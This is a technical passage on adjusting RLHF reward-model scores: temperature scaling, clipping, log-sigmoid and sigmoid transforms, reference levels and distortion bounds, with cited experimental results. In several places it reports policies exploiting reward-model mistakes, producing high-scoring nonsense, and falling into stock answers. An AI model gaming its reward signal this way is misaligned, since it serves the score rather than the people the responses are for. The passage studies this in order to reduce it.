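Developers can also leave a trained reward model as it is and adjust its scores before using them to train the policy. This takes little work and is easy to reverse. Some adjustments only stretch or shrink the scores, which has the same effect as changing β. Others flatten the top of the scale, so that two good responses get similar rewards.

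### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every score by a single number, T. The developer picks the T that minimizes the logistic loss on held-out comparisons,

−log σ((r_w − r_l) / T),

while keeping the reward model itself fixed. An overconfident model needs a T above 1 and an underconfident model a T below 1. The ranking of responses stays the same.

For the earlier reward model that gives a margin of 2.2 to pairs on which people split 60 to 40, the best T is 5.4. The optimal policy depends only on the reward divided by β, so training on the scaled scores at β = 0.1 has the same optimum as training on the original scores at β = 0.54. A developer who tries a range of β values and keeps the best policy gains nothing from scaling the rewards first.

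Temperature scaling is still useful for choosing a starting β. Longer training might double a reward model's margins, and a β that suited the old model would then be too small for the new one. If the developer temperature-scales both models on the same held-out comparisons, the same β should work about equally well for both.

Like a single β, a single T can't correct uneven errors. If half the held-out pairs are the ones above and the other half have a margin of 1.4, which is correct for an 80 to 20 preference, the best T is about 2.5. The scaled model then implies 70% for the first group and 63% for the second, so scaling reduces the first group's error but makes the model underconfident on the second.

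### Raising β in practice

If temperature scaling amounts to raising β, experiments that raise β directly show what to expect from it. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained several small models and sampled ten responses to each of 2,000 prompts to measure how much responses to the same prompt vary. The table gives their results for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained at β = 0.05 to summarize Reddit posts.

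| Model | Distinct word sequences | Similarity in meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| RLHF with a curiosity bonus | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The summaries became much more alike after ordinary RLHF. When Sun and colleagues raised β from 0.05 to 0.075, variety increased and the reward fell. This agrees in direction with the formula. If one summary is preferred to another 60 to 40 and the reference policy gives both the same probability, the formula predicts that the optimal policy's odds of producing the preferred summary rather than the other fall from about 3,300 to one to about 220 to one. Raising the sampling temperature during training from 0.8 to 1 had a smaller effect on variety.

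The lower reward is weak evidence that the summaries got worse, because the same reward model was used to train and score the policy, and a larger β can never increase the optimal policy's expected reward. In a similar experiment, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) raised β from 0.01 to 0.1. The reward fell, but another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rated the new policy's responses better more often. At the lower β, the policy had been exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

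The last row of the table shows that a curiosity bonus can increase variety without changing β. The bonus rewards the policy for choosing a token other than the most likely one, and it is larger when the resulting text is harder for a small auxiliary network to predict. The policy with the bonus wrote more varied summaries and scored about as well, but its summaries were still less varied than those of the model before reinforcement learning.

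### Why a nonlinear correction has to act on scores

Since one constant can't fix uneven errors, we might try correcting each margin according to its size. Suppose held-out comparisons show that margins of 2 are accurate but margins of 4 should be 3. We can easily apply this correction to a list of pairs, but policy training needs a score for each response.

For example, three responses, A, B and C, have scores of 4, 2 and 0. After the correction, A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, but A leads C by only 3. No three scores can produce these margins, because A's lead over C must equal the sum of the other two leads. The optimal policy's odds of A to C would be exp(4/β) if we computed them through B and exp(3/β) if we computed them directly.

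The reward margin of response A over C equals the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. Temperature scaling, which multiplies every margin by the same constant, is the only continuous correction to the margins that preserves all such sums. A nonlinear function g has to act on the individual scores instead. The margins are then differences such as g(r_A) − g(r_B), which always add up.

The overall level of the scores for a prompt is arbitrary, but shifting it moves the responses to a different part of the curve g. The developer therefore has to choose a reference level for each prompt and measure scores from it.

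### Clipping and the log-sigmoid transformation

Clipping replaces every reward above a ceiling with the ceiling and leaves lower rewards unchanged. Responses above the ceiling then all have the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps their odds relative to each other the same as in the reference policy.

A smoother version comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call a response good if people would prefer it to some reference response for the same prompt. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. The policy they want is

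π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × P(y is good)^(1/β).

This is the optimal policy under the usual KL penalty if the reward is the logarithm of the probability of being good:

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref).

This fits the Bayesian reading of RLHF. The test for a response is now whether a person prefers it to the reference response.

The transformed reward u rises almost one for one with the original score far below the reference level and levels off just below zero far above it. If two good responses score 3 and 6 above the reference level, their transformed rewards are −0.049 and −0.002, so a gap of 3 shrinks to 0.046. A poor response that scores 3 below the reference level gets −3.049, exactly 3 less than the lower of the two good ones.

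The table gives the optimal policy's odds at β = 0.1 with equal reference probabilities. The last column is for a 60 to 40 preference where the less popular response is at the reference level. The bottom row uses the sigmoid without the logarithm, a variant that Fu and colleagues propose.

| Reward | 6 above against 3 above | 3 above against 3 below | 60 to 40 preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 10 trillion to 1 | 10²⁶ to 1 | 58 to 1 |
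| Clipped at 3 above | 1 to 1 | 10²⁶ to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| Log-sigmoid | 1.6 to 1 | 10 trillion to 1 | 6.2 to 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1.6 to 1 | 8,500 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

Raising β to about 6.5 would also reduce the odds between the two good responses to 1.6 to 1, but the weaker good response would then be only 2.5 times as likely as the poor one.

The log-sigmoid transformation does less for mild preferences near the reference level. Its slope there is one half, so for small margins it has about the same effect as doubling β. Well below the reference level, it does almost nothing. If the less popular of the two responses scored 2 below the reference level, the odds would be 32 to 1.

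A very small β also makes the transformation ineffective. The transformed reward can rise at most log 2 above the reference level, so the odds of any response against one at that level can be at most 2^(1/β). This limit is 1,024 at β = 0.1 but about 10⁶⁰ at β = 0.005.

### Where to put the reference level

The reference level matters as much as the shape of the curve. The earlier example of the gentle story, the comic story and the one without the seal can illustrate this, with the same preferences (60 to 40 and 90 to 10 in favour of the gentle story) and β at 0.1.

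| Reference level for the log-sigmoid | Gentle | Comic | Without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 98% | 1.7% | below 0.0001% |
| 3 above the gentle story | 98% | 2% | below 0.0001% |
| Level with the comic story | 86% | 14% | below 0.0001% |
| 1 below the comic story | 72% | 28% | 0.006% |
| 3 below the story without the seal | 38% | 37% | 25% |

If the reference level is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. If it is too low, one story in four ignores the request, because a real failure then counts as little as a minor difference between good responses. A level in between gives a better result than any β could with the original scores. For example, setting the level 1 below the comic story's score gives more variety and fewer failures than a β of 0.3, which gave the comic story 21% and the story without the seal 0.05%.

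Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and trained two small models to predict the mean and spread of their scores. They used these predictions to estimate the 85th percentile for any prompt, which served as the level for helpfulness. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal, such as "I can't answer that".

A reference level set at a percentile adjusts to the level of the scores but not to how many responses are acceptable. If only 1% of the starting model's answers to a hard question are correct, the answer at the 85th percentile is probably wrong, and the transformation compresses the gap between correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. If nearly every answer to an easy prompt is acceptable, 85% of the answers fall below the reference level, where small differences in reward still strongly affect the policy.

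When Wang and colleagues applied the log-sigmoid to uncentred scores, which uses a single level for all prompts, the policy did worse than with the original rewards. Centring without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because it leaves the optimum unchanged.

### Experiments with squashed rewards

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using many values of β for each kind of reward so that they could compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. At every divergence, the log-sigmoid policies won more often, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge. Because the comparison holds divergence equal, the improvement can't be merely the effect of a larger β.

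They looked for stock answers but didn't measure how varied the responses to a single prompt were. The policies trained on the original harmlessness scores increasingly told people to consult a therapist, doctor or other professional, whatever the question. Those trained on the original helpfulness scores overused lists. Both patterns were much less common with the log-sigmoid. This is a loss of variety across prompts, unlike writing the same bear story every time, but the pursuit of higher scores is probably a similar cause.

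Fu and colleagues argue for a reward that is bounded above and below and rises fastest at the start of training. Their method, Preference as Reward, uses σ(r − r_ref), the implied probability that people prefer the response to one from the starting model. With more than one reference response per prompt, they average these probabilities. This average is the same kind of reward as in identity preference optimization, except that a Bradley-Terry model supplies the probabilities. One reference response worked about as well as ten.

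They compared it with other adjustments by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO for one pass over UltraFeedback. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each policy's responses with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
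| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

Training on the original reward produced nonsense that scored highly. Clipping the reward also failed, probably because the ceiling depended on a running mean and so rose with the policy's scores. In a separate test, fixed ceilings reduced the problem, and lower ceilings worked better.

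These results don't separate the effect of the reward's shape from that of its scale. All the runs in the table used a β of 0.005, and the sigmoid's slope is at most one quarter, so switching to it has at least the effect of raising β to 0.02. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum keeps the reward's shape and mostly shrinks the scores, yet it did nearly as well. The log-sigmoid may have done badly here because it needed a different β, which Wang and colleagues' comparison allowed for. In a second pass through the data, the win rate declined with minimum-maximum rescaling but not with Preference as Reward, so the shape may matter in longer runs.

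The advantage also varied between models and algorithms. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and GRPO, the original rewards had a slightly higher win rate than the squashed ones, about 84% compared with 81%. GRPO's normalization within each group can undo some of the squashing.

The reward model's implied probability that the policy's response would beat the starting model's matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts fairly well up to about 80%, which corresponds to a reward margin of 1.4. Above that, higher scores brought few additional wins. Flattening the top of the reward scale therefore removes the least reliable differences, at least as judged by another language model.

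Fu and colleagues measured win rates and reward but not the variety of responses, and their β was small enough to allow severe sharpening. At β = 0.005, the sigmoid still produces odds of about 8,000 to one between a response with a reward 6 above the reference level and one with a reward 3 above it. When one response is at the reference level and another is preferred to it 60 to 40, the odds are about 485 million to one.

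### Equal probability for every good response

Squashed rewards leave the reference policy's imbalances in place. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* removes them with mode-anchored reward augmentation. The method picks as its anchor z the most probable response under the reference policy among those that score above a threshold. Every other response y above the threshold then gets the reward r(z) + β log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]. The extra term cancels the reference probability in the formula for the optimal policy, so all responses above the threshold become equally likely. In the test that asked a model to write 1 or 2 at random, many runs with this method kept both answers at nearly equal rates. On creative questions, where the threshold was an upper percentile of each batch's rewards, the method averaged 4.14 distinct kinds of answer with the usual KL penalty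 and 4.62 with forward KL, compared with 3.88 to 3.96 for ordinary training. A separate reward model also scored the answers higher. But the standard errors were about 0.25, and the measure of variety in meaning did not improve. In a drug-design task, the method found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules on average, compared with 6,569 for the standard algorithm. The main risk is that the bonus grows as a response becomes less probable under the reference policy, so if the reward model mistakenly scores a garbled text above the threshold, training pushes the policy to produce it as often as a good response.

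### The cost to the average user

Another way to judge these methods is by how well the policy serves people with different tastes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))), where κ (β in the paper) measures how reliably choices follow utilities. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces.

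If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about κ/2, even with unlimited users, because a choice reveals little about how much the user cares. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average, reaches this limit, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with κ when a KL limit restricts the policy.

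Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses. For example, let κ be 10, and suppose nearly everyone has a utility of 0.1 for response a, 0 for b and 1 for c, while one person in 5,000 has a utility of 1 for b and 0 for the others. Almost all the comparisons involve c, which nearly always wins. But b beats c slightly more often than a does because of the few people who prefer b, so the fitted reward for b is about 0.09 higher than for a. 73% of people would choose a over b, but the dataset has too few comparisons between the two to change this result.

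Now suppose the reference policy writes a and b equally often, and c so rarely that the policy can't shift to it within the KL limit. A limit of log 2, or 0.69, allows the policy to move entirely to b. RLHF makes that move, which gives an average utility of 0.0002. Always writing a would give 0.1, so the distortion is about 500. The reward model's error is small, but sharpening turns it into a large loss of utility. With a KL coefficient of 1 instead, the policy would stay close to an even split between a and b, with an average utility of nearly 0.05.

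*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to the mismatch in this kind of example, where the comparisons mostly involve responses that the reference policy hardly ever generates. It shows that, in a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion of RLHF with reward clipping grows roughly in proportion to κB, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion is proportional to κ, the best possible up to a constant factor.

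This is a good reason to collect comparisons on responses sampled from the reference policy. It is weaker support for clipping, because Oko and colleagues attribute the improvement to matching the distributions, not to clipping. Average utility also doesn't measure variety. A policy that always writes the story with the highest average utility has the lowest possible distortion, even if four in ten people prefer the other story.
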